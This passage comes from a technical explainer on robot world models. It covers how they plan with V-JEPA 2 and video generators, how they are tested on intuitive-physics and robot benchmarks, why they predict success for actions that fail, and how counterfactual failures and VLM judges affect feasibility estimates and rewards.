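5. Repeat for other candidates and choose the one with the best score.

In V-JEPA 2, the user specifies the goal with a photograph of the desired result. Let z be the representation of the current image, z_g that of the goal image, and s the present position of the gripper. For candidate actions a₁, …, a_T, the predictor P outputs the representation it expects after the last action. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

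E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁,

which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted numbers and the goal's numbers. Suppose a representation had only two numbers and the goal was (0.2, 0.9). An action with a predicted result of (0.3, 0.7) would score 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and one with a predicted result of (0.8, 0.4) would score 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the planner would prefer the first. V-JEPA 2's real representations contain about 360,000 numbers per image.

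Because the planner can't try every possible movement, it draws random candidates, keeps those with the lowest scores, draws new ones near them, and repeats this several times. The robot then carries out only the first action, takes a new picture and plans again, so it can correct earlier mistakes.

The score E ranks actions but does not estimate feasibility. Some candidate always has the lowest score, even if every candidate would fail. A world model can estimate feasibility more directly if engineers run the robot's policy inside it many times:

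Pr(success | s, g, e, π) ≈ predicted futures that succeed / all predicted futures.

This estimate is only as accurate as the predictions, and a person or an automated scorer must still score each predicted future as a success or failure.

### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. First, they hid parts of videos and trained an encoder and a predictor together to predict the representations of the hidden parts, using more than a million hours of internet video. The encoder could make every prediction perfect by giving all videos the same representation, but that representation would be useless. To prevent this, they took the prediction targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

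This first stage involved no robot actions. In the second, they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on robot movements and the images that followed them. They used less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings of a one-armed robot. The recordings included successes and failures, and the training did not use labels to tell them apart. A predictor can learn from failures what a poor grasp leads to, whereas a policy trained to imitate the recordings would learn to copy the mistakes.

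They then tested the model on the same type of arm in two laboratories that were not in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a VLA trained by imitation on over a million recordings and then on all of Droid. The table shows success rates over ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
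| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These are strong results for so little robot data, although the task design made planning easier. For picking and placing, the planner received two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, so a person had already worked out the main steps. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well. The robot succeeded more often at placing the box than at just grasping it, even though placing it also requires a grasp, so the choice of goal images, or chance, must have affected the rates considerably.

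They also planned with an early version of NVIDIA's video-generating model Cosmos, which they had trained further on Droid. In one laboratory, Cosmos never successfully picked and placed either object, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. These results show how slow planning by generating video can be, but they are weaker evidence that pixel models predict physics less well, because the Cosmos planner searched far fewer actions.

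### Robots inside generated video

Cosmos 3, a much newer generator, handles text, images, video, sound and actions in one network. NVIDIA defines actions as "causal variables that induce changes in the world state". For a robot arm, an action records how the gripper moved and turned between frames and how far it is open. Given a first frame and 16 actions from the Droid dataset, the model predicts the next 16 frames.

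NVIDIA compared these predictions with the real recordings using peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the average squared pixel error falls. The larger version of Cosmos 3 scored 26.04 decibels and an earlier model, Ctrl-World, scored 22.99, a gap that corresponds to about half the squared error. Without an intermediate stage of training on actions from robots, vehicles, cameras and people, the same Cosmos 3 model scored 22.69, so ordinary video had not taught it everything it needed to predict the effects of actions.

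Action data also helped when NVIDIA turned the smaller Cosmos 3 model into a robot policy. On RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks, the policy succeeded in 39.7% of trials with detailed instructions, compared with 28.1% for π0.5. Without the intermediate action training, its success rate was 30.2%, about the same as π0.5's.

PSNR is a crude measure of whether a predicted video shows the right consequence of an action. NVIDIA acknowledges that a plausible future need not match the recording pixel for pixel, and considers PSNR useful only over short periods. PSNR can also miss the most important errors, such as showing a mug still in the gripper when it actually slipped, because they may affect only a few per cent of the pixels.

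*Ctrl-World* (2025) reports a more practical test, in which further training on data generated by its world model raised a policy's success rate on new instructions from 38.7% to 83.4%. But the model can fail on precise interactions, and according to the paper it is unlikely to be accurate enough to improve how skillfully a policy physically carries out familiar instructions. The gain therefore shows that generated video can help a robot work out what to do, but it may not help with physical details such as how hard to grip.

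Google DeepMind's work with its video generator, Veo, comes closest to estimating feasibility as a success rate. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict four camera views from a sequence of robot poses. They then ran policies for a two-armed robot in the generated video for eight seconds at a time, and people judged whether each attempt succeeded. They checked the predictions against more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

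Across eight policies and 80 scene-instruction combinations, the simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones. It also predicted which changes to a scene would lower success most. For the best policy, the largest drop came from a new object to handle, followed by a new background and then distracting objects. Predicted and real success rates across these conditions had a correlation of 0.86, though there were only a handful of conditions.

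However, the predicted success rates were too low. For example, predictions of 30%, 40% and 50% for policies that really succeed 50%, 60% and 70% of the time would correlate perfectly with the real rates but would all be 20 points too low. Engineers could use such a simulator to choose which policy to deploy, but not to judge whether the robot's chance of success is high enough to let it try. Choromanski and colleagues also found that the model simulated contact poorly, especially with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

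Some predictions were useful even without accurate rates. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot went for a banana, a more familiar object, instead. In another video, the simulated robot closed a laptop without removing a pair of scissors, and the real robot did the same when the researchers set up the scene with props.

### Surprise at impossible events

Researchers also test world models without giving them a task. The method comes from studies of infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. A model sees the start of a video and predicts the rest, and its surprise is the distance between the prediction and what really follows:

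surprise = d(predicted representation, actual representation).

The model passes if its prediction error is higher for an impossible video than for a matching possible one. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, had significantly higher prediction error for impossible events on three such benchmarks. The paper concludes that a model can acquire intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a later model whose prediction error rose when objects suddenly jumped to new positions in simple simulated tasks.

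*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Its videos come in sets of four so that appearance alone would not show which ones are possible. For example, a ball that rolls straight down a path is possible if the path is clear but impossible if a brick blocks it. The table shows accuracy on the original IntPhys and on IntPhys 2, where guessing gives 50%.

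| Judge | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos (4B) | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (a VLM) | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

The models' scores on IntPhys 2 are slightly inflated, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. Later work has not closed the gap. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.3% for a model that predicts a compact code for how the scene changes and then turns the code into video. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues that images and video may be the wrong training data. Poor memory is another possible cause, since a model that forgets a hidden ball cannot detect a problem when the ball fails to reappear.

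A model may also contain knowledge that its surprise score doesn't reflect. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) tested this by training classifiers on the internal activations of video generators and encoders. The classifiers identified impossible events in IntPhys 2 with roughly 55% to 68% accuracy, so the models hold some relevant information, but apparently little that a classifier can easily extract.

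Surprise scores are also hard to interpret. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each case the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is normal on a platform and impossible over a gap, but V-JEPA 2's average surprise score was higher for stopping in both cases. The scores reflected the type of motion, regardless of whether it was possible.

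Hristov and colleagues then used separate videos to set a cutoff score above which a video would count as "impossible". This cutoff wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball came to rest on the platform. A robot that treated surprise as a sign of infeasibility would therefore reject some ordinary outcomes.

Averaging surprise over a whole video can also obscure whether a model responded to the impossible event. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, measured surprise separately at the place and time of each violation. For one V-JEPA model, trained on video from cameras worn by young children, the local and overall scores led to different results on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, only the overall score was right, so the model passed because of something other than the impossible event. In the other 24, only the local score was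 right, and averaging had hidden a correct response.

Because of these problems, V-JEPA's 98.3% does not prove that it understands solid objects, and a score of 57.5% does not prove that V-JEPA 2 cannot plan a grasp. For planning, it matters more whether a model's predictions change correctly when the action changes. Hristov and colleagues tested this in three models that take actions as input. They kept the real outcome fixed and gave each model either the true action or a wrong one. Wrong actions raised the prediction error in all three models, though changing an object's colour also affected the error.

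### Contact and support in generated robot videos

*WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 video generators depict robots at work. Every generator received the same 300 tasks, each consisting of a first frame and an instruction. A judge model trained on human ratings then checked each video for six kinds of physical error and for whether it followed the instruction.

All 13 models scored lowest on the same two physical criteria. The first, contact causality, requires objects to move only when something touches them in a way that could move them. A video fails if, for example, a mug rises while the gripper is empty. The second covers support and motion, and a video fails if an object hovers or falls at the wrong speed. Success in most robot tasks depends on these aspects of physics.

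For six of the models, the table shows the share of videos that met each criterion. The last column is the instruction score minus the contact score, which is the smallest possible share of videos that followed the instruction but broke contact causality.

| Model | Contact causality | Support and motion | Followed the instruction | Followed it with impossible contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | 85.1% | 84.7% | 99.0% | at least 13.9% |
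| Seedance 2.0 | 86.0% | 85.7% | 98.4% | at least 12.4% |
| MiniMax H3 | 83.0% | 83.3% | 98.6% | at least 15.6% |
| Wan2.2 (14B) | 78.7% | 78.7% | 95.9% | at least 17.2% |
| Cosmos 3 | 57.9% | 57.2% | 88.7% | at least 30.8% |
| LTX-2.5 Distilled | 39.0% | 39.1% | 88.6% | at least 49.6% |

According to this judge, about half or more of LTX-2.5 Distilled's videos show the robot completing the task through contact that could not have worked. A planner that checked only whether the task appeared complete would count these videos as evidence that the task is feasible.

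The percentages are uncertain because the judge makes many mistakes. It agreed with human ratings 73.7% of the time overall, but only 69.5% on contact and 65.8% on support, where guessing would give about 50%. It also seems to have trouble telling these two criteria apart, since no model's scores on them differ by more than 0.7 percentage points. The ranking of the criteria is more convincing than the individual scores because it was the same for strong and weak generators. The best models still do much better than older ones such as CogVideoX1.5, which met the contact criterion in only 9% of its videos.

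### A realistic video of the wrong outcome

WorldPhy gave its models instructions in words, not exact robot movements, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a video shows the consequence of a particular action. A model can generate a physically possible video that shows the wrong outcome for the action.

Suppose a robot is about to close its gripper 2 cm to the left of a mug's handle. In reality, the fingers would close on air and the mug would stay on the table. The generated video could go wrong in several ways:

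| Property | What it requires | How the video could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visual realism | The video looks like a real recording | The mug flickers or changes texture |
| Physical plausibility | Some real event could look like this | The fingers close on air and the mug rises anyway |
| Faithfulness to the action | This action would have this result here | The gripper drifts 2 cm to the right, takes the handle and lifts the mug |

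The last video might get full marks for realism and physics, because robots do lift mugs by the handle. But it wrongly shows the planned movement succeeding, so a robot that relied on it would attempt the movement and fail.

This kind of error is likely when a model pays too little attention to the action. If it ignored the action completely, it would at best generate futures v from the scene s according to

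p(v | s) = Σₐ p(a | s) × p(v | s, a),

where p(a | s) is how often each action a occurs in such scenes in the training data. Every one of these futures could follow from some action, so all would be plausible, but a given future would match the planned action only by chance. Since most recorded attempts to pick up a mug succeed, the most common future would also be a successful one.

A model's predicted video can also follow the action exactly and still show the wrong result because the model has incorrectly inferred a hidden fact, such as whether a closed box is full. Better visual quality would not correct this error.

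Comparing generated videos with recordings of real events can expose such errors. Shang and colleagues used a benchmark that does this, Physics-IQ Verified, on which PhiZero scored 41.2, the larger Cosmos 3 model 39.5 and the generator Wan2.2-5B 21.2. In one of Wan2.2-5B's videos, a tennis ball's collision with a rubber duck looks convincing, but the duck doesn't move. *RoboProbe* warns that undetected errors of this sort can lead to wrong judgments about whether an action is feasible.

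Testing faithfulness for a robot also requires comparing actions that differ only slightly. For wrong actions, Hristov and colleagues used reversed movements or no movement, which are much easier to tell from the right action than a movement that leaves the gripper 2 cm off target. In one reaching test of V-JEPA 2, the correct movement was 10 cm, and the model's score was best at about 5 cm in the same direction. The robot could make up the distance by planning again after each step, but the model could easily have been wrong about whether a single 10 cm movement would reach the handle.

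## Why world models predict success for actions that fail

World models tend to predict success for actions that fail, a tendency researchers call optimism bias. Suppose again that a robot is about to close its gripper 2 cm to the left of a mug's handle, and its world model shows the mug rising anyway. One cause is that most training recordings show successes. Another is that each scene usually appears with only one action, which would remain a problem even if the recordings contained many failures.

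### What one action per scene leaves open

Suppose a training set contains 100 recordings of mugs that look alike. The robot closes its gripper on the handle every time and lifts the mug in 95 of them. Two models could learn different things from these recordings:

| Action | What the recordings show | Prediction of a model that uses the action | Prediction of a model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
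| Close on the handle | 95 successes, 5 failures | 95% success | 95% success |
| Close 2 cm to the left | Nothing | 5% success | 95% success |

Both models fit the recordings equally well, because their predictions differ only for an action the recordings don't include. More recordings of the same kind would not distinguish the models, no matter how many were added. The five failures don't distinguish them either, because they followed the same action as the successes.

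Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove this in general. Their Proposition 1 assumes that the situation x always determines the recorded action, so that a = π(x). For any model f(x, a), there is then a second model that looks only at the situation,

h(x) = f(x, π(x)),

and makes the same prediction on every training example. Its training error is therefore identical, so a low training error can't show that a model has learned what actions do.

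The proposition shows that training allows a model to ignore the action, but it doesn't show that real models do. A network that has seen grippers close on air beside bottles may predict the same failure with mugs. Real recordings also vary somewhat in how people do the same task. Xu and colleagues acknowledge such limits, and their proof uses a simpler training objective than released world models do.

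A model can also take the action into account and still be too optimistic. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, suggest that predictions combine what usually happens in a scene with a weaker influence from the action:

p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, action).

If the scene alone makes success 19 times as likely as failure, and a bad action divides those odds by 5, the combined odds are 19 to 5 in favor of success. The model therefore still predicts success about 79% of the time.

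Training on recordings of a success and a failure from the same situation would penalize a model for ignoring the action. Such a model has to give both attempts the same probability of success. Its best choice is 50%, which gives a total logarithmic loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.39, for the pair. A model that gives the successful action 88% and the failing one 12% has a loss of only about 0.25. Xu and colleagues make essentially this argument in a second proposition, and it is why they train on such pairs.

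### Observing and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal theory distinguishes between seeing an action happen and making it happen. A model trained on recordings learns the first of these probabilities, while a robot choosing an action needs the second:

p(outcome | situation, action) and p(outcome | situation, do(action)).

Feasibility is a question about interventions, since it concerns what happens if this robot runs this policy here. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, observations alone almost never settle such questions. Answering them takes experiments or assumptions about how the data arose.

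*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) gives the conditions under which the two probabilities are equal for a robot. One is that nothing missing from the recordings influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. A policy that sees only the recorded images meets this condition even if a box's weight is hidden, because the weight can affect the policy's choice only through what the recordings show.

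A human operator may know more than the camera records. Suppose operators know which boxes are heavy and lift only the light ones quickly, with 95% success. Quick lifts would work on 10% of heavy boxes, and half of all boxes are heavy. A robot that lifted every box quickly would succeed 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 52.5% of the time, but a model trained on the recordings would predict a 95% success rate.

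Another condition is that the recordings include the action in question. As Yang and colleagues note, a policy that always does the same thing in the same situation provides no evidence about the alternatives, even if nothing is hidden. The recordings in the mug example don't meet this condition. If the robot sometimes chose its actions at random, its recordings would meet both conditions, but random movements can break things and seldom resemble a serious attempt that narrowly fails.

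The third level of Pearl's theory concerns what would have happened in the same situation if the action had been different. Success rates alone aren't enough to answer such questions, because two actions that each work on half of all boxes might work on the same half or on opposite halves. Estimating feasibility doesn't require this level, but returning to the same starting state and trying a different action is a very direct way to learn what the action contributes, and it is easy to do in a simulator.

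### How common the bias is

MiraBench, released in May 2026, measures optimism bias as

Pr(model predicts success | the action fails),

which is the share of failing actions for which the model predicts a false success. Yang and colleagues started from recordings of successful tasks, most of them by a humanoid robot, and kept the first image while changing the action. They used six changes: weakening the grip, releasing the object early, opening the gripper too soon during transport, shaking the arms, tilting the wrists by 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees), and extending the approach by 30% so that the hand overshoots.

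Of the 12 model configurations tested, six took motor commands and six took written instructions that described the mistake. One instruction had the robot drop an apple before it reached the crate, which largely gives away the outcome, so the written version was probably easier.

The table shows eight of the configurations. The last column is 100% minus the benchmark's score for preserving failures.

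| Model | Input | Completed the task with the normal action | Optimism bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo (2B) | Motor commands | 14% | 51.3% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 (2B) | Motor commands | 92% | 76.9% |
| DreamDojo (14B) | Motor commands | 18% | 87.2% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 (14B) | Motor commands | 92% | 87.2% |
| Cosmos-GR1 (14B) | Motor commands | 54% | 84.6% |
| Wan2.1 (14B) | Text | 58% | 12.8% |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96% | 43.6% |
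| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100% | 64.1% |

The models marked GR1 had further training on the humanoid's recordings. For the smaller DreamDojo model, this training raised task completion from 14% to 92% but also raised optimism bias from 51.3% to 76.9%. We would expect this if the recordings taught the model what success looks like but not what prevents it. Larger models were no less biased. Wan2.1 had the lowest bias, but annotators in a pilot study found only 6.9% of its videos physically plausible, and a model will have low optimism bias if its videos rarely show a recognisable success.

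The study's design makes the exact percentages doubtful. The automated judge counts a case as optimistic if the object looks the same in the normal and altered videos in most of seven late frames, even if the task fails in both. The larger DreamDojo model completed only 18% of normal tasks, so many of the 87.2% of its cases counted as optimistic were probably failures in both videos. Such cases show that altering the action did not change the predicted outcome, but not that the model predicted success.

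Yang and colleagues also assumed that every altered action would fail, without running any of them. Xu and colleagues ran altered actions of the same six types on a simulated arm, and 1,196 of 1,680 attempts still succeeded. Even at the highest severity, only 158 of 336 failed. The two studies used different robots, tasks and sizes of change, so these rates can't be applied directly to Yang and colleagues' actions. But some of the predictions that MiraBench counts as optimistic may have been correct.

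### Training on failures that really happened

CureWM, the method that Xu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, turns successful demonstrations into tested alternatives:

1. Take a successful demonstration and divide it into approach, grasp, carry and place.
2. Change the actions from a chosen moment onward, at several levels of severity.
3. Run each altered sequence from the original starting state and record whether it succeeds.
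4. Train the released model further on both the successes and the failures, along with its original data.

An altered sequence that fails is a counterfactual failure. The method needs no new network or training objective.

The main experiments used Cosmos Policy on simulated tasks from LIBERO. The model predicts a robot's actions, future images and a value for how well the attempt will turn out. Its official training data contained 2,000 recordings, including 300 failures by a robot policy. The released model still distinguished successful actions from failing ones no better than chance on the LIBERO-Goal tasks, with an AUROC of 0.497.

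CureWM added 242 counterfactual failures and 580 altered attempts that succeeded, all from LIBERO-Goal. The baseline received the same amount of further training, but only on the official data. In the table, optimism is the share of failing actions with a predicted value above 0.5, and the value gap is the average predicted value for successful actions minus the average for failing ones. False failures are successful attempts with a predicted value of 0.5 or less. Xu and colleagues call these false positives because they treat failure as the positive class.

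| Tasks | Model | Optimism | Value gap | AUROC | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | Baseline | 79.5% | 0.003 | 0.495 | 31.0% |
| | CureWM | 30.2% | 0.282 | 0.743 | 38.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Baseline | 64.0% | −0.011 | 0.522 | 36.3% |
| | CureWM | 47.7% | 0.081 | 0.629 | 35.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | Baseline | 53.8% | 0.004 | 0.466 | 57.4% |
| | CureWM | 37.4% | 0.086 | 0.587 | 59.4% |
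| LIBERO-10 | Baseline | 2.5% | −0.001 | 0.483 | 99.1% |
| | CureWM | 2.5% | 0.003 | 0.493 | 99.4% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the model became much better at separating successful from failing actions, and some of the improvement carried over to two sets of tasks with no counterfactual training data. The 30.2% is from the best of four training runs, which averaged 37.9%. All but 53 of the 484 failures in the LIBERO-Goal test came from demonstrations in the official data. On those 53, optimism fell from 28.3% to 11.3%.

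The LIBERO-10 results show that a model can rarely predict false success and still be unable to tell success from failure. Both models predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but they also predicted failure for about 99% of successes. Discounting partly explains the missed successes, because training multiplies the reward for success by 0.99 for each remaining step. A certain success more than 69 steps away therefore has a value below 0.5, and LIBERO-10 contains long tasks. But discounting doesn't explain the AUROC of 0.493, which doesn't depend on a cutoff and shows that the model could not rank successes above failures.

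### Which failures help

A lack of failures does not appear to be the whole problem, because adding more of them does not always correct it. Xu and colleagues first repeated the 300 policy failures already in the official data. Optimism barely changed, at 78.3%, and the value gap was 0.004.

They then collected new policy failures, but the policy failed in only 238 of 8,000 attempts, mostly on two of the ten tasks. They compared 140 of these failures with 140 counterfactual ones, keeping the number of failures per task, the successful examples and the length of training the same.

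| Training data | Optimism | Value for failing actions | Value for successful actions | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official data only | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With fresh policy failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With counterfactual failures | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Adding the fresh policy failures lowered the value the model assigned to all actions, whereas adding the counterfactual failures lowered it mainly for actions that fail, as expected from the argument about matched pairs. About half of the policy failures had a recorded success from the same starting state, but the actions differed from the first step onward, so the model had little evidence about which difference caused the failure.

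The comparison favours counterfactual failures in one respect, because the test also consisted of counterfactual failures, made with the same six types of change. Policy failures may teach a model about mistakes that this test doesn't include. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and don't conclude that policy failures are ineffective in general.

Checking the outcomes also mattered. Labelling every altered attempt a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded, lowered optimism on the training failures to 10.3%, below CureWM's 16.9%. But optimism on new failures was 57.9%, and the value gap was 0.103 instead of 0.282. The average value for successful actions in training dropped to 0.147, so the model had mostly learned to give low values to altered movements.

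Removing the 580 successes from training also made the results worse, with optimism between 43% and 49%. Examples of weak grips that still hold show the model that not every weak grip fails, and how the ones that hold differ from the ones that fail.

### What the repaired models still get wrong

The gains on LIBERO-Goal came from only some kinds of mistake. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips, from 0.57 to 0.78 for early releases and from 0.41 to 0.72 for tilted wrists. AUROC hardly changed for shaking arms, overshooting or objects slipping during transport. For tilted wrists, false failures also rose from 35.0% to 68.4%, so the model more often predicted failure for tilts that work.

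Training on one kind of mistake did not reliably reduce optimism about another. When Xu and colleagues left tilted wrists out of the training data, optimism about tilted wrists rose from 57.6% to 69.7% in one set of tests. When they left out weak grips, optimism about weak grips still fell, from 60.0% to 24.0% in one training run and to 40.0% in another.

Better predictions did not make the robot better at its tasks. Across the four sets of LIBERO tasks, the policy succeeded 96.55% of the time after CureWM training and 96.80% after baseline training. In RoboCasa, a simulated household, an early version trained on altered grasps had the largest value gap of any version tested, but its success at opening a drawer fell from 28 out of 30 attempts to 17. Cosmos Policy uses the same network to predict outcomes and choose actions, so training it on failed attempts can also teach it to reproduce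 them. Longer training brought the drawer task back up to 26. The most direct use of a feasibility estimate is to pick the best of several candidate actions, but doing this with the predicted values produced no statistically established benefit.

CureWM also worked to some extent on a real arm picking up and placing a cup. These tests used Ctrl-World, which generates video, and counted a prediction as optimistic if its final image was closer to a recorded success than to a recorded failure. Predictions were optimistic for 27 of 30 failing actions with the baseline and for 10 of 30 with CureWM. This measure seems to overstate the problem. In half of these tests, it counted 13 of 15 predictions as successes before the repair and 6 after it, whereas people counted 8 before and none after.

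The cup tests provide little evidence about where success turns into failure. Tilting the wrist was the only change with which the robot ever succeeded. In the second round of tests, every tilt succeeded, while every weak grip, early release and slip failed. A model could score well by recognising the type of change, without judging how weak a grip can be before the cup drops. CureWM also had 145 training recordings, compared with 31 for the baseline. Training on the cup did not help when the robot had to pick up a cube.

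### Rewarding physically plausible failures

Running thousands of altered actions requires a simulator or an available robot. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tries to avoid this. It changes where a recorded movement ends, has the world model generate videos of the result, and uses a VLM to score the videos for visible defects. The VLM learned from human labels on thousands of generated videos, and reinforcement learning then trains the world model to produce videos with fewer defects.

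When a predicted video shows a mug rising beside an empty gripper, a viewer can see that the prediction is wrong without running the action. Li and colleagues tested the model on 160 altered actions. People found defects in how the robot and objects interacted in 48.1% of the videos before DreamTrue's training and 6.3% afterwards. Another model, GE-Sim 2.0, had such defects in 7.5% of its videos without that training.

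The VLM receives only the generated video, so its reward measures plausibility rather than feasibility. The method can help correct implausible outcomes, but not an error that looks physically possible, such as a wet mug staying in the gripper when the real one would slip.

Li and colleagues also checked the success rates that the world models predicted. Four VLAs performed three two-armed tasks in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator, and the world models then generated videos from the same 240 action sequences. The table compares people's judgments of success in the videos with the simulator's results. The error is the average difference in success rate across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty.

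| Measure | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in success rate | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |
| Average overestimate | 5.42 points | 0.42 points |
| Rank correlation with real success rates | 0.850 | 0.937 |
| False successes among 144 failures | 26 | 12 |
| False failures among 96 successes | 13 | 11 |

These are good results, but they don't show that counterfactual training reduced the error from 12.92 to 7.08 points. Ctrl-World is a different model with different training data, and Li and colleagues give no success-rate error for DreamTrue before its counterfactual training. DreamTrue also uses more accurate camera positions, which made its videos follow the actions more closely. The overestimate of 0.42 points is small partly because 12 false successes and 11 false failures almost cancel out.

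### Ranking policies and finding the boundary

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) set a harder test the same month. DreamTrue generated video from actions that a policy had already chosen based on observations from the conventional simulator. In WorldFailBench, the policy chooses each action based on the video generated so far, so an early mistake by the world model can change all of the robot's later actions. It tests seven world models, including Ctrl-World and DreamDojo but not DreamTrue.

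For one part of the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues looked for places where a small change in the scene makes a policy fail. They moved, turned or resized one object in steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. When the success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points between neighbouring steps, they treated the two scenes as a candidate boundary pair. They selected 60 pairs in RoboTwin and measured the real success rates again with new runs, to avoid relying on a first result that was due to chance. Then they ran the same policies in each world model.

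In one comparison, turning a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees cut a policy's real success rate from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted that the success rate would increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

Across all seven models and 60 pairs, 400 of the 420 predictions (95.2%) understated the change. Part of this follows from the choice of pairs, because no prediction can overstate a real fall in success from 100% to 0%. The direction of the change is a fairer test. The best model for each kind of change got the direction right in 68.5% of cases for changes in position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size. When Zhang and colleagues compared two sets of runs in the conventional simulator, the directions agreed in at least 95% of cases.

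The models did worse on LIBERO, where none predicted the direction of change correctly more than 17.5% of the time. This is far below the 50% expected from guessing because predictions of no change count as wrong. For example, turning a book from 40 to 50 degrees cut a policy's success at putting it in a caddy from 100% to 70%, but three models predicted 0% at both angles. These predictions were too pessimistic, so removing optimism bias would not have been enough to make the models predict the drop.

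DW05, one of the seven models, was the best at predicting which policies succeed more often in RoboTwin. The success rates it predicted had an average correlation of 0.597 with the real ones, while repeated runs in the conventional simulator reached 0.942. For changes in orientation and size, it got the direction right in only about 30% of boundary pairs. It also poorly predicted where in a task each policy tends to fail, with a correlation of 0.052.

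DreamTrue's 0.937 is not directly comparable with DW05's 0.597, because DreamTrue's correlation covers three tasks together. A model can achieve part of that correlation by distinguishing harder tasks from easier ones. Zhang and colleagues compared five policies within each task and then averaged the results, which removes that advantage. Nobody has reported how well DreamTrue finds boundaries.

A world model can rank policies perfectly without locating any boundary, because a policy's overall success rate is an average over many scenes. Suppose cups stand anywhere from 0 to 40 cm from a robot's starting position, with every distance equally likely. Policy A always succeeds up to 20 cm and never beyond, and policy B always succeeds up to 10 cm and never beyond. A world model that has learned only each policy's average would predict the following:

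| Distance to the cup | A's real success | Predicted for A | B's real success | Predicted for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 cm | 100% | 50% | 100% | 25% |
| 10–20 cm | 100% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 20–40 cm | 0% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The model predicts both averages exactly and ranks A higher, so an engineer could rely on it to choose which policy to install. But a robot running A could not use it to decide which cups to reach for. The model gives cups at 18 cm and 24 cm the same 50% chance of success, although A always picks up the first and never the second.

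## What happens when these judgments are used as rewards

An engineer choosing between two policies can use a judge that is wrong about some attempts, as long as the average scores put the policies in the right order. Such errors matter more in reinforcement learning, because training makes whatever behavior earned a high score more common. If a judge keeps mistaking one kind of failure for success, the robot learns to fail in that way.

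### Why 90% accuracy can be too low

Suppose a VLM accepts 90% of successful attempts and 10% of failed ones. The share of its rewards that go to successful attempts depends on how often the robot succeeds. The table shows two cases with 1,000 attempts each.

| Robot's success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Share of accepted attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
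| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

If the robot succeeds with probability p, and the judge accepts a share a of successes and a share f of failures, the last column is

ap / (ap + f(1 − p)).

Robots often start near the first row, since people mostly use reinforcement learning for tasks that a robot still fails. About two-thirds of the rewards then go to failures. That share rises to 85% if the robot succeeds 5% of the time and a less accurate judge recognises only 77% of successes and 77% of failures. This accuracy is in line with the best balanced accuracy that Navasardyan and colleagues found.

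Such rewards can still be useful if the errors are random. If p is the robot's true success rate, the rates in the table give an average reward of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, which rises with p. The robot should still learn the task, but it will need more attempts.

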